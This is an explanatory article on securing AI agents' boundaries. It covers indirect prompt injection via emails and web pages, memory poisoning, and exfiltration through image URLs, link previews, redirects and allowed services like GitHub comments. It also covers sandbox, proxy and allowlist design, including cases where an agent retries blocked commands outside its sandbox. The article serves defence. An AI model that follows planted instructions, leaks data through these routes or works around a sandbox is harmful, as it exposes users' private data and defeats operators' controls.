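# Boundary controls for AI agents: limiting what leaves, checking what enters and protecting stored user preferences

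## What crosses an AI agent's boundary and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works on a user's task by calling tools such as a browser, a mailbox or a code runner. The model only produces text. When that text is a tool call, a structured request naming a tool and its arguments, the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model. The agent's boundary is every point where data passes between its environment and outside services or people. Ingress is the content that enters, including web pages, emails, files and the results of tool calls. Egress is the data that leaves, including messages, web requests and addresses that another program will fetch. Boundary controls are the safeguards on this traffic and on whatever the agent stores between sessions.

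The main reason for boundary controls is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content that the agent will read, and the model follows them as if its user had given them. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* classes this as a kind of social engineering, in which a third party misleads the model. The agent may then send private data to someone who should not have it (exfiltration) or take an action the user never wanted. Criminals have begun to try it. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails aimed at both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant.

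Email is a convenient example because anyone who knows the user's address can put text in front of the agent. Suppose an assistant reads its user's inbox, summarises new messages and sends replies. It also has persistent memory, meaning notes it keeps between sessions on the user's preferences, such as whom to answer first, what tone to take and which address the accountant uses. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) uses a very similar hypothetical product, "Email-Bot", as a test case, but without the memory.

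### One stream of text

The assistant works in a loop. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) divides a typical agent's loop into six steps, two of them optional. The model first receives the user's request and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. It may then fetch stored material relevant to the request, and it may reason about what to do. Next it writes a tool call, and the software executes the call and adds the result to what the model has already read.

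So when the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail and a reply to anything urgent, the model soon has in front of it the developer's rules, the user's one sentence, some preferences from last month and a dozen messages, several of them from strangers. A conventional program would take these through separate inputs. An agent keeps them all in a single context, with text markers to show where one kind ends and the next begins. Everything gets "glued together into a sequence of tokens", as Simon Willison wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). (Tokens are the word fragments that models process. Willison is the programmer who coined the term prompt injection in 2022.)

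The markers help, but *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats them as good engineering practice that falls short of a hard security boundary. An experiment on the inside of models suggests why. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in five different role labels (system, user, tool result and so on) and trained a simple classifier to tell the labels apart from the model's internal activations. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could only learn the trace that a label leaves. They then labelled text written in a user's style as a tool result. In three models, the style outweighed the label, and the classifier put the probability that this was user text at between 79 and 88 percent. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the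 success rate also rose with the degree of confusion, from 2 percent in the lowest band to 70 percent in the highest.

Could better training remove the confusion entirely? Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, proved that nothing inside such a model can guarantee it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a given word gets the same numbers whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. Later layers mix in context, so the question becomes how well anyone could recover the author from the mixed result. If trusted and untrusted text are equally common, the lowest achievable error rate is

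error = ½ × (1 − TV),

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of text lie inside the model: 0 when they are indistinguishable, 1 when they never overlap. At a distance of 0.98, even a perfect judge would get the source wrong one time in a hundred. The rest of the proof concerns rewording. A secure model's decisions about tools, refusals and memory writes should not change when untrusted text changes its form but keeps its meaning. Training can only cover finitely many of the endless possible variations.

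The proof is more limited than its conclusion suggests. Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the two kinds of text overlap in the deeper layers; the measurements by Ye and colleagues are better evidence on that point. The security property is also weak, since a model that obeyed every planted instruction, regardless of phrasing, would satisfy it. And an error rate above zero might still be tiny. The exceptions matter most for boundary controls, because the theorem does not apply where a mechanism outside the model decides on tool calls and memory writes.

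The success rates of prompt injection attacks have changed quickly. In December 2025 Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as saying that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". Anthropic's later model Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. This progress makes the pessimism of 2025 look somewhat dated, but the rate still isn't zero. It also depends heavily on the number of attempts, which matters for an email assistant because a stranger can send it as many messages as they like. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites success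 rates against the older Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments of 4.7 percent after one attempt, 33.6 percent after ten and 63.0 percent after a hundred.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, an older attack on databases that programmers now largely prevent. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. A carelessly written website would paste whatever a visitor typed into a form straight into the text of a query and send it to the database. A visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the part meant as data and begin a new command.

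The fix was the parameterised query. The program sends the query with a gap for the visitor's text, and the database works out the query's structure before the text goes in. The text then cannot act as a command, whatever it contains, so nobody has to recognise a malicious visitor. Narisetty and colleagues find the same pattern in the cures for buffer overflows, where data spills into memory that controls a program, and cross-site scripting, where a visitor's text runs as code on a web page. In each case engineers got further by fixing the structure than by trying to detect bad input.

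A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell commands from data, but an English sentence can be either, depending on who wrote it and why. "Please send the signed contract to Anna" is an instruction when the user types it and information when it appears in a forwarded thread. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that a database engine distinguishes instructions from data, while a language model only predicts the next token. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever mitigate prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

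Researchers are still trying to build the missing structure. *Post-Training Large Language Models with LLMON* (2026) describes a format that puts each instruction and each piece of data in its own typed block with an identifier. The model is meant to act only on explicit calls that name the blocks to use. The researchers trained two models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, on 4.6 billion tokens, including examples with up to three competing instructions. This format is closer to a parameterised query than a plain marker is, but the models learn to keep instructions and data separate through training, whereas a database always enforces that separation.

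David C suggests treating a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as a parser with a bug. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with fewer privileges tricks into misusing them. On this view, designers should assume that someone will eventually confuse the model, and limit what it can do when that happens.

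### Who is trusted, and what an attacker can do

A threat model defines whose input is trusted, what an attacker controls and what could be lost. Narisetty and colleagues describe one they consider standard for agents. The system prompt and what the user types are trusted. Everything else is untrusted: documents, web pages, tool results, email, output from other agents and persistent memory.

Two of these labels, the ones for user input and memory, are less secure than they look. When the email assistant's user pastes in a paragraph from a website, it arrives with the user's authority although a stranger wrote it. Wang and colleagues classify stored material that an agent retrieves as partly trusted, and note that most research treats it as fully trusted. "Partly trusted" seems the right label for the assistant's preference notes, at least until someone can show where each note came from.

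The attacker in this model controls at least one untrusted channel, knows how the system and its defences work, and can adjust the attack after each failure, but cannot alter the model or the software that enforces the rules. An attacker can easily get these powers against the email assistant, because anyone can send email to its inbox. The text doesn't have to look like an attack. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that outside researchers had tried on ChatGPT in 2025. It reads like routine office correspondence about a restructuring, and in testing it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI compares spotting such a message to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, which makes the task hard for a detector (software that screens incoming content for planted instructions).

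Some attacks fall outside this threat model. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Anthropic's browser assistant, Claude for Chrome. The assistant ran certain built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that a person had clicked, so another browser extension could trigger a task that read the user's mail. The designers had apparently not counted the click as an input crossing the agent's boundary, and the attack worked without the model misreading anything.

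Narisetty and colleagues name two things at risk, the secrecy of the data an agent can reach and the integrity of its actions. The assistant should not reveal the user's mail, and it should not send, delete or pay for anything because a stranger told it to. Their list counts writes in general as actions, but changes to the assistant's stored preferences should be listed separately because the harm can be delayed and repeated. An email sent in error does its damage at once and leaves a copy in the sent folder, while a false preference may do nothing for weeks and then influence every session that recalls it. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) lists memory poisoning, in which an agent stores false or hostile content that affects later sessions, separately from prompt injection.

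### Two rules of thumb, tried on the email assistant

According to Willison's well-known "lethal trifecta" test, an agent is vulnerable to data theft when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An attacker can plant instructions in the untrusted content that tell the agent to read the private data and send it out. Removing any one of the three prevents this kind of theft.

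The email assistant combines private data, untrusted content and external communication, and its inbox contains the first two. Without access to private data it couldn't read email, and if it ignored strangers it would miss the first message from a new client. That leaves external communication to restrict, and the obvious step is to let the assistant write drafts but not send them. Willison warns that loading an image or offering the user a link to click can also carry information out. An allowlist limits these routes by permitting only named destinations.

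Meta's Agents Rule of Two builds on the trifecta and turns it into a design limit. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties within one session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not run autonomously. It needs supervision by a person who approves its actions or by some other reliable check.

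Meta describes three versions of its Email-Bot. As a [BC] agent, it processes mail only from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. This keeps out most planted text, though a friend can forward a stranger's message or lose control of an account. As an [AC] agent, it has no access to sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. This is safe but doesn't help someone manage a real inbox. As an [AB] agent, it reads all mail but sends messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Only the [AB] version keeps most of the value of a working assistant. Its weak point is the person checking, and Meta acknowledges that a compliant design can fail when a user confirms a warning without reading it.

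Some harms don't require any data to leave. For example, a stranger's email could lead the assistant to record a false preference about which messages the user wants to see. Next week's summaries would then leave out something the user needed, even if the assistant had no way to send mail or reach the web. The trifecta doesn't cover this harm because it concerns only theft. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison, writing as simonw (2025), called this the one problem with the trifecta and welcomed Meta's rule because it includes "changing state", which covers other kinds of damage.

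Whether Meta's rule covers changes to the agent's own memory depends on what counts as state. Meta's examples of [C] are all outside the agent: reservations, web forms and changes to production systems. Meta does not say whether memory counts too. If it does not, the [AB] assistant may rewrite the user's stored preferences after reading a stranger's email and still comply with the rule. If memory does count, each write to it needs the same approval as an outgoing email.

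Meta applies the limit to each session separately and treats a new context as a fresh start, but persistent memory carries information from one session to the next. A session in which the assistant reads only mail from friends looks like [BC]. However, if the assistant also recalls a note that a stranger's message prompted last month, the memory reintroduces property [A]. Treating all recalled memory as untrusted, as Narisetty and colleagues do, prevents this, but every session that uses preferences and private mail would then need approval before it could send anything. The alternative is to record where each preference came from, known as its provenance.

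Willison also objected that Meta's original diagram marked the combination of untrusted input [A] and the power to change things [C] as safe, since it can do harm without any private data. Meta agreed that the label was misleading, changed it to "lower risk", and explained that [B] covers any system that matters to the user, private or not. By that definition, a preference store is arguably a sensitive system itself. Meta also described the rule as a minimum bar, which is probably the best way to use it.

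A rule that David C credits to a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista addresses the stored preference more directly. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. An assistant that has just read a stranger's message may not read the inbox, send mail in the user's name or edit the user's preferences, because the stranger may not do these things. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from answering most of its mail without help, so it works better as a way to find dangerous combinations than as a finished design.

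### An inventory for the email assistant

Any of these rules requires a list of what the agent takes in, sends out and keeps. OpenAI's enterprise guide has useful questions for making this list: what information the agent can access or change, which destinations it can reach, which low-trust inputs can influence its plans, and which effects would be hard to reverse or notice. The table below gives the answers for the email assistant, assuming it can open links and another company hosts its model.

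| | Item | Who can write or receive it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| In | System prompt | The developer | Little, if outsiders cannot edit it |
| In | User's request | The user, and the author of anything the user pastes | A stranger's text gains the user's authority |
| In | New mail and attachments | Anyone who knows the address | Planted instructions |
| In | Web pages behind links | Whoever controls the page | Planted instructions |
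| In | Approval clicks | The user, or other software on the same computer | An approval that the user never gave |
| Out | Sent mail | Any address | Private data leaves; strangers speak in the user's name |
| Out | Web requests, including those for images and links | Whoever runs the server | Private data leaves although no email does |
| Out | Deleting, moving or archiving mail | The mail provider | Messages disappear from view |
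| Out | Summaries | The user | The user acts on something false |
| Out | Text sent to the model | The company that hosts it | Another company holds private mail |
| Stored | Mail archive | The user and every past correspondent | Theft of private data; old planted text comes back |
| Stored | Preferences | The assistant, after reading any of the above | A false preference influences later sessions |
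| Stored | Mailbox credentials | The assistant's software | A thief gets in without needing the assistant |
| Stored | Activity logs | The assistant's software | A second copy of private mail leaks |

The rows for logs and summaries are easy to overlook. A log that helps investigate an attack has to record much of what the model read, so it also stores private mail. Summaries matter because a misleading one can lead the user to take a harmful action themselves.

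The next step is to connect the rows. OpenAI calls this source-sink analysis. A source is a way to influence the system, a sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, and an attacker needs both. The trifecta describes the path from new mail to sent mail but misses the one from new mail to preferences. For each path, the enterprise guide suggests asking what the "maximum completed effect" is, meaning the most serious outcome the agent can produce before someone or something independent has to decide. If the assistant needs approval to send mail but not to update its notes, that outcome may well be a changed preference. The answer also changes whenever someone connects a new tool. Calendar access, for example, adds private data to read, invitations that strangers can write and another way to send information out.

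## Restricting the network destinations an agent can reach

Connecting an agent to a calendar adds a few destinations to its inventory, but an agent with a command line can run programs that try to contact any server on the internet. Coding agents use a command line to write code, install packages that strangers wrote and run the results, often on a developer's own computer, which may also hold passwords and private source code. OpenAI has published detailed egress controls for Codex, as have Anthropic for Claude Code and NVIDIA for OpenShell, a product that runs other companies' agents in a restricted environment.

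Suppose a coding agent has to fix a bug in a Python project. It needs to reach PyPI, the registry from which Python programmers install shared code; GitHub, which keeps the project's files and their history in a repository; and the company that hosts its model. It has no reason to contact anyone else, so egress control should allow connections to these three destinations and block all others, even after planted text has taken over the agent.

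### Start with a sandbox

A sandbox is an environment in which the operating system limits what a program can read, write and contact. NVIDIA's AI Red Team, which attacks AI agents to find their weaknesses, explains why the operating system should enforce these limits in *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*. An agent's own software can inspect a command before it starts, but it can't follow the programs that the command launches. For example, a test runner looks harmless but runs whatever code the test files contain. Operating-system limits apply to every process in the sandbox, however it started.

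The Red Team treats three controls as mandatory: blocking network access to arbitrary sites, blocking writes outside the agent's working folder, and blocking writes to configuration files wherever they are. Anthropic points out that an agent with open network access could send out the user's login keys, and that an agent able to write anywhere could tamper with the system until it gets network access.

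A sandbox may cover less than its user expects. Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the processes they start. The built-in file and web tools follow separate permission rules, and various helper programs run with the user's full access. The sandbox is off by default. If a component it requires is missing, Claude Code runs commands unsandboxed, and when the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may retry it outside the sandbox. Administrators can change each of these behaviours in the settings. Codex uses its local sandbox by default, but OpenAI's *Permissions* notes that the rules for local commands do not govern app connectors, external tool servers or browser use. The Red Team would put the whole agent and everything it starts into one sandbox. Anthropic suggests the same to users who want a single boundary.

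Claude Code and Codex rely on sandboxing tools that share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system, so a flaw in the kernel could let code escape the sandbox. The Red Team recommends a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, and says the extra overhead is often modest compared with that of the model calls.

### No network, or a short list

Default-deny egress blocks all outbound traffic unless a rule permits it. The opposite approach, blocking only a list of forbidden servers, fails as soon as an attacker sets up a server that isn't on the list.

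The strictest restriction is to give the agent no network access. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives this as the default for Codex tasks that run in OpenAI's cloud. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the two phases of such a task. Setup scripts first install the project's packages with full internet access. The software then removes any secrets and starts the agent offline. Planted text can't steer the setup phase because the model isn't running yet, although a malicious package could still misuse the open connection. The drawback is that an agent can't fetch another package if it discovers halfway through that it needs one.

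According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Code on the web*, a cloud session with its network disabled can still communicate with Anthropic's servers, and this "may allow data to exit". An agent whose model runs elsewhere always has at least one open route, its connection to the model. Web search can be another route. By default, Codex answers searches from an index that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching the live page, but OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted.

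The alternative is a short allowlist, and products differ in where they start:

- Claude Code's local sandbox starts with an empty list, and in an ordinary session the user decides when a command needs a new domain.
- Claude Code's cloud sessions start with what Anthropic calls "Trusted" access, which covers package registries and other domains on a standard list.
- Copilot, GitHub's coding agent, also starts with a recommended list. Users can extend it, opt out of it for a tighter setup or disable the firewall, according to GitHub's *Configure internet access for Copilot coding agent* (2025).
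- Cursor's cloud agent has internet access by default and leaves egress controls to the customer, according to Cursor's *Secrets & Network*.

Working offline suits a task whose packages are known in advance, as they probably are for a bug fix. A list suits exploratory work.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes how default deny affects an attacker, based on six months of testing by its Red Team. Without egress controls, an attacker could open a direct connection into the agent's environment and work from there. With strict controls, the testers had to do everything through the agent itself, which meant keeping it cooperative, getting past its output filters and restarting sessions when it began to refuse. This made their attacks slower and less reliable but did not stop them. The Red Team gives no success rates.

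### A proxy outside the sandbox

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. An egress proxy must run outside the sandbox, where the code it restricts can't alter it, and all outbound traffic from the sandbox must go through it.

On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command in a separate network space with no link to the real network. On a Mac, the operating system by default blocks all connections except the one to the proxy. Claude Code gives the command the proxy's address through standard settings that many programs read. The proxy checks the requested server's name against the allowed and denied domains, then makes or refuses the connection. A program that ignores the settings gets no connection. OpenShell works similarly. With Docker, for example, it disables the container's networking and leaves one private channel to the component that enforces the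 rules.

Some legitimate software can't use a proxy. In Claude Code's sandbox, for example, most database drivers fail even when their server is on the allowlist. The user can exempt such a tool from the sandbox, but it then runs with no network limits. In the local version of Codex, the proxy is optional, and if a user turns on network access without it, commands can contact any server directly.

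The proxy can also have bugs. SecurityWeek reported two flaws in Claude Code's network filter, both since fixed. One caused the filter to allow all traffic when it was instructed to block all traffic. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the post that introduced the sandbox, said that even a successful prompt injection would be "fully isolated". Anthropic's current documentation says the sandbox reduces risk but is not a complete isolation boundary.

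The biggest choice in designing a proxy is whether it decrypts traffic. Nearly all web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can identify the server's name and little else. Claude Code's proxy works this way by default, so it needs no special certificates and never reads the contents of a connection. However, it relies on the server name the program provides. Anthropic warns that code in the sandbox might name a permitted server and reach a different one, a technique known as domain fronting.

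NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* explains that OpenShell decrypts traffic by default. It creates a certificate authority for each sandbox and makes the programs inside trust it, so the proxy can read their requests. The proxy can then check that the server named inside a request matches the actual destination, and it can apply rules to individual requests. But some services require the client's own certificate and don't work through such a proxy, so users have to exempt them, and the proxy passes their traffic along unread. A decrypting proxy also handles unencrypted passwords and private code, so a break-in there would be serious. For the bug-fixing agent, decryption seems worth the trouble, because all GitHub repositories share one server name and only the decrypted request shows which repository the agent is trying to reach.

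### What a rule can match

Filtering by domain is the simplest method. It works without decrypting traffic, and a person can review the list of domains in a minute. The exact matching rules still matter. In Codex, a rule for \*.example.com covers api.example.com but not example.com itself, a deny rule always overrides an allow rule, and a lone asterisk permits any public server that no other rule denies.

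Ready-made allowlists save effort but are less safe. Codex's "Common dependencies" preset contains 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and sourceforge.net, and the bug-fixing agent needs about three of them. Willison found OpenAI's overall arrangement sensible, with access off by default and an allowlist for those who turn it on. But PromptArmor, a security vendor, warns in *Configuring Codex securely across every platform and use case* that the preset includes several routes for data to leave, and that researchers have demonstrated working attacks through them. GitHub's *Network Permissions* describes a finer-grained scheme for its automated workflows, in which users add the domains of one programming ecosystem at a time. OpenAI's policy for its own staff is also narrower than its preset. The sample configuration in *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) allows Microsoft's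 login server and OpenAI's own subdomains, blocks one text-sharing site and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Rules can also match a web request's method, which indicates its purpose, and its path, the part of the address after the server name. The GET method retrieves something, while POST, PUT and DELETE usually send, replace or remove something. Codex's cloud version can restrict an agent to GET and two other methods that normally only read. OpenShell can also match the path, so it can allow access to a single repository. By default, however, OpenShell only logs requests that break these method and path rules and still forwards them, so that users can test a policy before enforcing it.

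OpenShell's third filter checks which program is making the connection. In NVIDIA's example, git (the standard tool for managing code history) can reach GitHub and the installer pip can reach PyPI, but the agent's own program can reach neither. OpenShell records a fingerprint of each program file on first use and refuses the connection if the file later changes. The filter stops a script that the agent has just written from contacting GitHub directly. It does little if the permitted program is a general-purpose one such as Python, because every Python script then gets the same access. A permitted program can also pass its access on to the programs it starts, so code that pip runs during an installation may get pip's access.

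Allowlists tend to grow as users approve new destinations. The Red Team recommends requiring a new approval each time an agent asks to exceed its limits, because one legitimate approval can enable later abuse. But Claude Code lets users approve a domain permanently, and OpenShell, made by the Red Team's company, keeps an approved destination for as long as the sandbox exists.

### Name lookups and internal addresses

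Connecting to a server by name requires looking up its numeric address in the domain name system (DNS). The lookup normally sends the requested name to a server that the domain's owner controls, so data in the name can leak without any connection that a filter could refuse. The Red Team recommends limiting lookups to designated trusted resolvers, the servers that answer such queries. The proxies in Claude Code and OpenShell reduce the problem by looking up a name only after it passes the policy check.

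The proxy should then check which IP address the name resolves to. An allowed name can point to a machine inside the company's network, perhaps by mistake or because whoever controls the name changed its address after an earlier check (DNS rebinding). On a rented cloud machine, the most dangerous internal destination is the metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which gives programs information about the machine they run on and can issue temporary credentials for the cloud account.

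OpenShell blocks that address, and no setting can override this. Since version 2.1.284, Claude Code's proxy has refused any name that resolves only to local addresses, including the metadata service. Earlier versions connected to whatever address an allowed name resolved to. The check doesn't cover requests to numeric addresses, which depend on the allowlist and the user's permission mode. Codex's proxy blocks local and private addresses by default and refuses names whose lookup fails. OpenAI describes this check as best-effort, because full protection would require connecting to the exact address the proxy checked. Where an attacker might control DNS, OpenAI advises also enforcing egress limits at a lower layer of the network.

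These blocks interfere with ordinary work because developers often test websites on their own computers. OpenAI's sample configuration for its staff therefore permits connections to the local machine.

### Secrets the agent never holds

In the Red Team's tests, egress controls stopped the testers from sending credentials out over the network, but the testers still obtained several by leading agents, over many messages, to reveal them in the chat window. Across its tests, the team saw credentials in environment variables, command histories, repositories and configuration files. A sandbox doesn't necessarily hide these. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files, and restricts only the secrets that the user lists.

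Blocking a secret is simple, but it stops the agent from logging in with it. Masking instead gives the program in the sandbox a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real value when a request goes to a permitted server. The agent can then use GitHub without holding a token that could be stolen. The proxy has to decrypt the traffic to make the swap, so Claude Code users must first turn on an experimental setting. They should also name the servers that may receive each secret, because otherwise the proxy will supply it to every domain on the allowlist. Some kinds of signed requests to Amazon's cloud fail under masking, and on a Mac, Claude Code blocks credential files instead of masking them. OpenShell also gives the agent placeholders, and ties each one to particular servers, ports and paths.

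Convenient shortcuts can undo these protections. NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, a tutorial for OpenShell, has the user paste a GitHub token into the conversation, although it later points to a way to supply credentials automatically. The Red Team advises keeping secrets out of the model's context entirely.

Masking a credential does not reduce the access it grants. Claude Code's cloud sessions keep git credentials outside the sandbox, and a proxy logs in on the agent's behalf, but a session can still access every repository that the connected GitHub account can access. The Red Team recommends using a short-lived token with narrow permissions and revoking it as soon as the task ends.

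### Refusals as a source of information

A refused connection often means only that the allowlist lacks an entry, but sometimes it is the first sign of an attack. Copilot adds a warning about the refusal to the pull request, the proposed change that a person reviews. OpenShell logs the server, the method, the path, the rule that applied and the reason for the refusal. When a security alert arises from its staff's use of Codex, OpenAI has an AI agent compare the user's original request with the tool calls, approvals and network decisions that followed, and pass its analysis to the security team. Customers who want similar records must turn on Codex's log export, which is off by default.

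In NVIDIA's tutorial, the user also revises the policy in response to refusals. The user copies the reason for a refusal into a second coding agent, which runs outside the sandbox and drafts a looser policy for the user to review. The review matters because a planted instruction may have caused the refused request. The log should also include the connections that the proxy allowed, since data that leaves through a permitted server produces no refusal.

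### An allowlist for one bug fix

The table adapts the policy in NVIDIA's tutorial to the bug-fixing agent, assuming the agent is Claude Code. Its registry entries are read-only, as in the baseline policy for NVIDIA's product NemoClaw. That policy restricts the JavaScript package registry to GET requests from a single program and does not include GitHub.

| Destination | What the rule permits | Why the agent needs it | What it still exposes |
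|---|---|---|---|
| pypi.org | pip, GET only | Finding packages | The names of the packages it asks for |
| files.pythonhosted.org | pip, GET only | Downloading packages | The sandbox, to code that runs during installation |
| github.com, fetching from one repository | git, GET and one POST path | Reading the project | The model, to instructions planted in the project's files |
| github.com, pushing to the same repository | git, one POST path | Submitting the fix | Anything the agent can read, to everyone who can read the repository |
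| api.github.com, same repository | GitHub's command-line tool, all methods | Pull requests and issues | Private data, through comments and descriptions; settings that the token can change |
| api.github.com/graphql | GitHub's command-line tool, queries and three kinds of writing | The same tool relies on it | Any repository that the token can reach |
| api.anthropic.com | Claude Code, all methods | Running the model | The whole conversation, to the model's host |

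The registry rows are risky even though only package requests go out, because installing a package can run code. The Red Team finds it extremely effective to have an agent install a malicious package. It recommends allowing installations only from validated repositories and blocking them from arbitrary addresses. With Codex's two-phase arrangement, both rows could be removed before the agent starts.

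GraphQL, in the sixth row, is a query language that puts the details of a request in the request body. OpenShell can limit the type of operation, so the tutorial's policy permits creating an issue and forbids deleting a repository. Its rules don't restrict which repository the operation applies to, so that limit has to come from the token's permissions.

The tutorial's complete policy has another gap, which the table leaves out. Its git rules permit only one repository, but a package manager block carried over from OpenShell's default lets pip and Python contact github.com and api.github.com without any rules on method or path. According to NVIDIA, such an entry permits every kind of request, so the one-repository limit applies to git but not to a Python script. Reviewers can catch this kind of gap by reading all of an allowlist's entries for each server name together.

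### What an allowed service can carry out

OpenAI illustrates the danger of internet access with a bug report containing a planted instruction that leads Codex to send the project's latest change to an outside server. A short allowlist blocks this because the server isn't on it. But if the list includes GitHub, Codex could still leak the change by posting it in a GitHub comment. Filtering by server name doesn't separate the user's repository from a stranger's, and a rule that permits comments allows leaks along with useful comments. The same problem affects any allowed service that accepts free text and shows it to other people, such as an issue tracker, a file store or a messaging system.

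OpenAI acknowledges that its domain rules do not determine whether an allowed destination is trustworthy. NVIDIA calls every allowed destination a potential path for exfiltration, and Anthropic warns specifically about github.com.

The easiest response is to allow only read-only HTTP methods, such as GET. This blocks most uploads, but it also breaks tools that use POST to read data, as Git does when it fetches code (see the table). A GET request can still send text out in its URL, so links and images need separate checks.

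Path rules can confine the agent to one repository, but they require decrypting the traffic and someone who knows the service well enough to say which paths do what. Scoped credentials achieve something similar because GitHub rejects a write that the token doesn't permit, even if the proxy lets it through. However, someone has to issue and revoke the tokens, or run a service that does, and a token limits only what the agent does in its user's name.

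Content inspection is the only response that looks at the text itself. Anthropic leaves it to customers, who can replace the built-in proxy with one that decrypts and examines traffic. Claude Code's allowlist, approval prompts and check for local addresses no longer apply to traffic the replacement handles, so the replacement has to provide those controls itself. OpenShell inspects methods, paths and types of operation, but these don't show whether a permitted comment contains something private. A filter can search for access tokens, which often have a recognisable format, but confidential plans and customer details are harder to detect because they have no such format and a model can reword them.

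For the bug-fixing agent, the repository is the hardest destination to secure, because the agent's task is to push code there. Anything it leaks in a push can be read by everyone who shares the repository, or by anyone at all if the repository is public. Network rules can't change that, so the most useful precaution is to limit what the agent can read before it pushes.

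## Stopping leaks through links, images and messages

People who share a repository can see what an agent leaks in a push, but data leaked inside a web address may leave no trace on the user's screen.

To fetch a page, a program sends the page's address to the server that hosts it. In weather.example/today?city=Leeds, the part before the slash identifies the server, and the rest specifies what the server should return. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that websites commonly record the addresses they receive. If the address contained a line from someone's inbox instead of a city name, an attacker who owned the server could read that line in the log, even if the server returned only an error. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because the attacker's server decrypts the address when it receives the request.

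For private data to leak this way, a model must put it into a web address, usually because of planted text, and some software must request that address. Clicking a link sends the request, but several ordinary features send it without a click.

### Requests that nobody clicks on

Images are the best-known case. To display an image from the web, a chat program must request it from the server that holds it. Microsoft (2025) describes how planted text can make an assistant include an image in its answer, with the user's data in the image's address. The browser requests the image as soon as it displays the answer, which sends the data to that server. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported this flaw to OpenAI and Microsoft in early 2023. Microsoft blocked such images in Bing Chat that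 May, and OpenAI added its first checks in December. Researchers have since found dozens of similar flaws in other AI products.

Link previews can leak data in much the same way. When someone posts a link in Slack or Discord, the chat system fetches the page to show its title and a picture, which programmers call unfurling. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) warned that a chatbot with access to private data could post a link that leaks the data when the preview loads, even if nobody clicks it. PromptArmor's *Threat Intelligence* found that OpenClaw, an agent that people often use through messaging apps, has this weakness by default on Telegram.

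A redirect is a server's instruction to fetch a different address. Browsers follow redirects automatically, so software that checks only the first address can send data to a server it never checked.

Even a message to the user can leak data. Willison, in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, describes a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork, which could email its own user without approval. The messages could contain images loaded from outside servers, so opening one could send the user's data to an attacker.

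Checking the assistant's final answer catches few of these leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to summarise web pages whose titles, descriptions or text contained planted instructions. The agent sent out private data in about 89 percent of 480 runs, and checks on its answer missed 95 percent of those leaks. The 89 percent figure is a poor guide to current products, because the researchers used a small model with minimal instructions and placed the secrets directly in its context. The 95 percent figure is more informative, since a stronger model's answer would not necessarily reveal a leak either. In the same tests, defences in the prompt helped only a little, while domain allowlists and checks on the whole chain of redirects did considerably better.

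### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's emails and files. In January 2025 Aim Security built a working attack, EchoLeak, in which a single outside email could make Copilot leak this material. Reddy and Gujral (2025) analysed the case, CVE-2025-32711, in *EchoLeak*. The employee never had to open the email. Copilot could retrieve it later while answering an ordinary question, then add to its answer an image whose address contained sensitive details. The attack exposed whatever Copilot had retrieved from any messages and files the employee could read.

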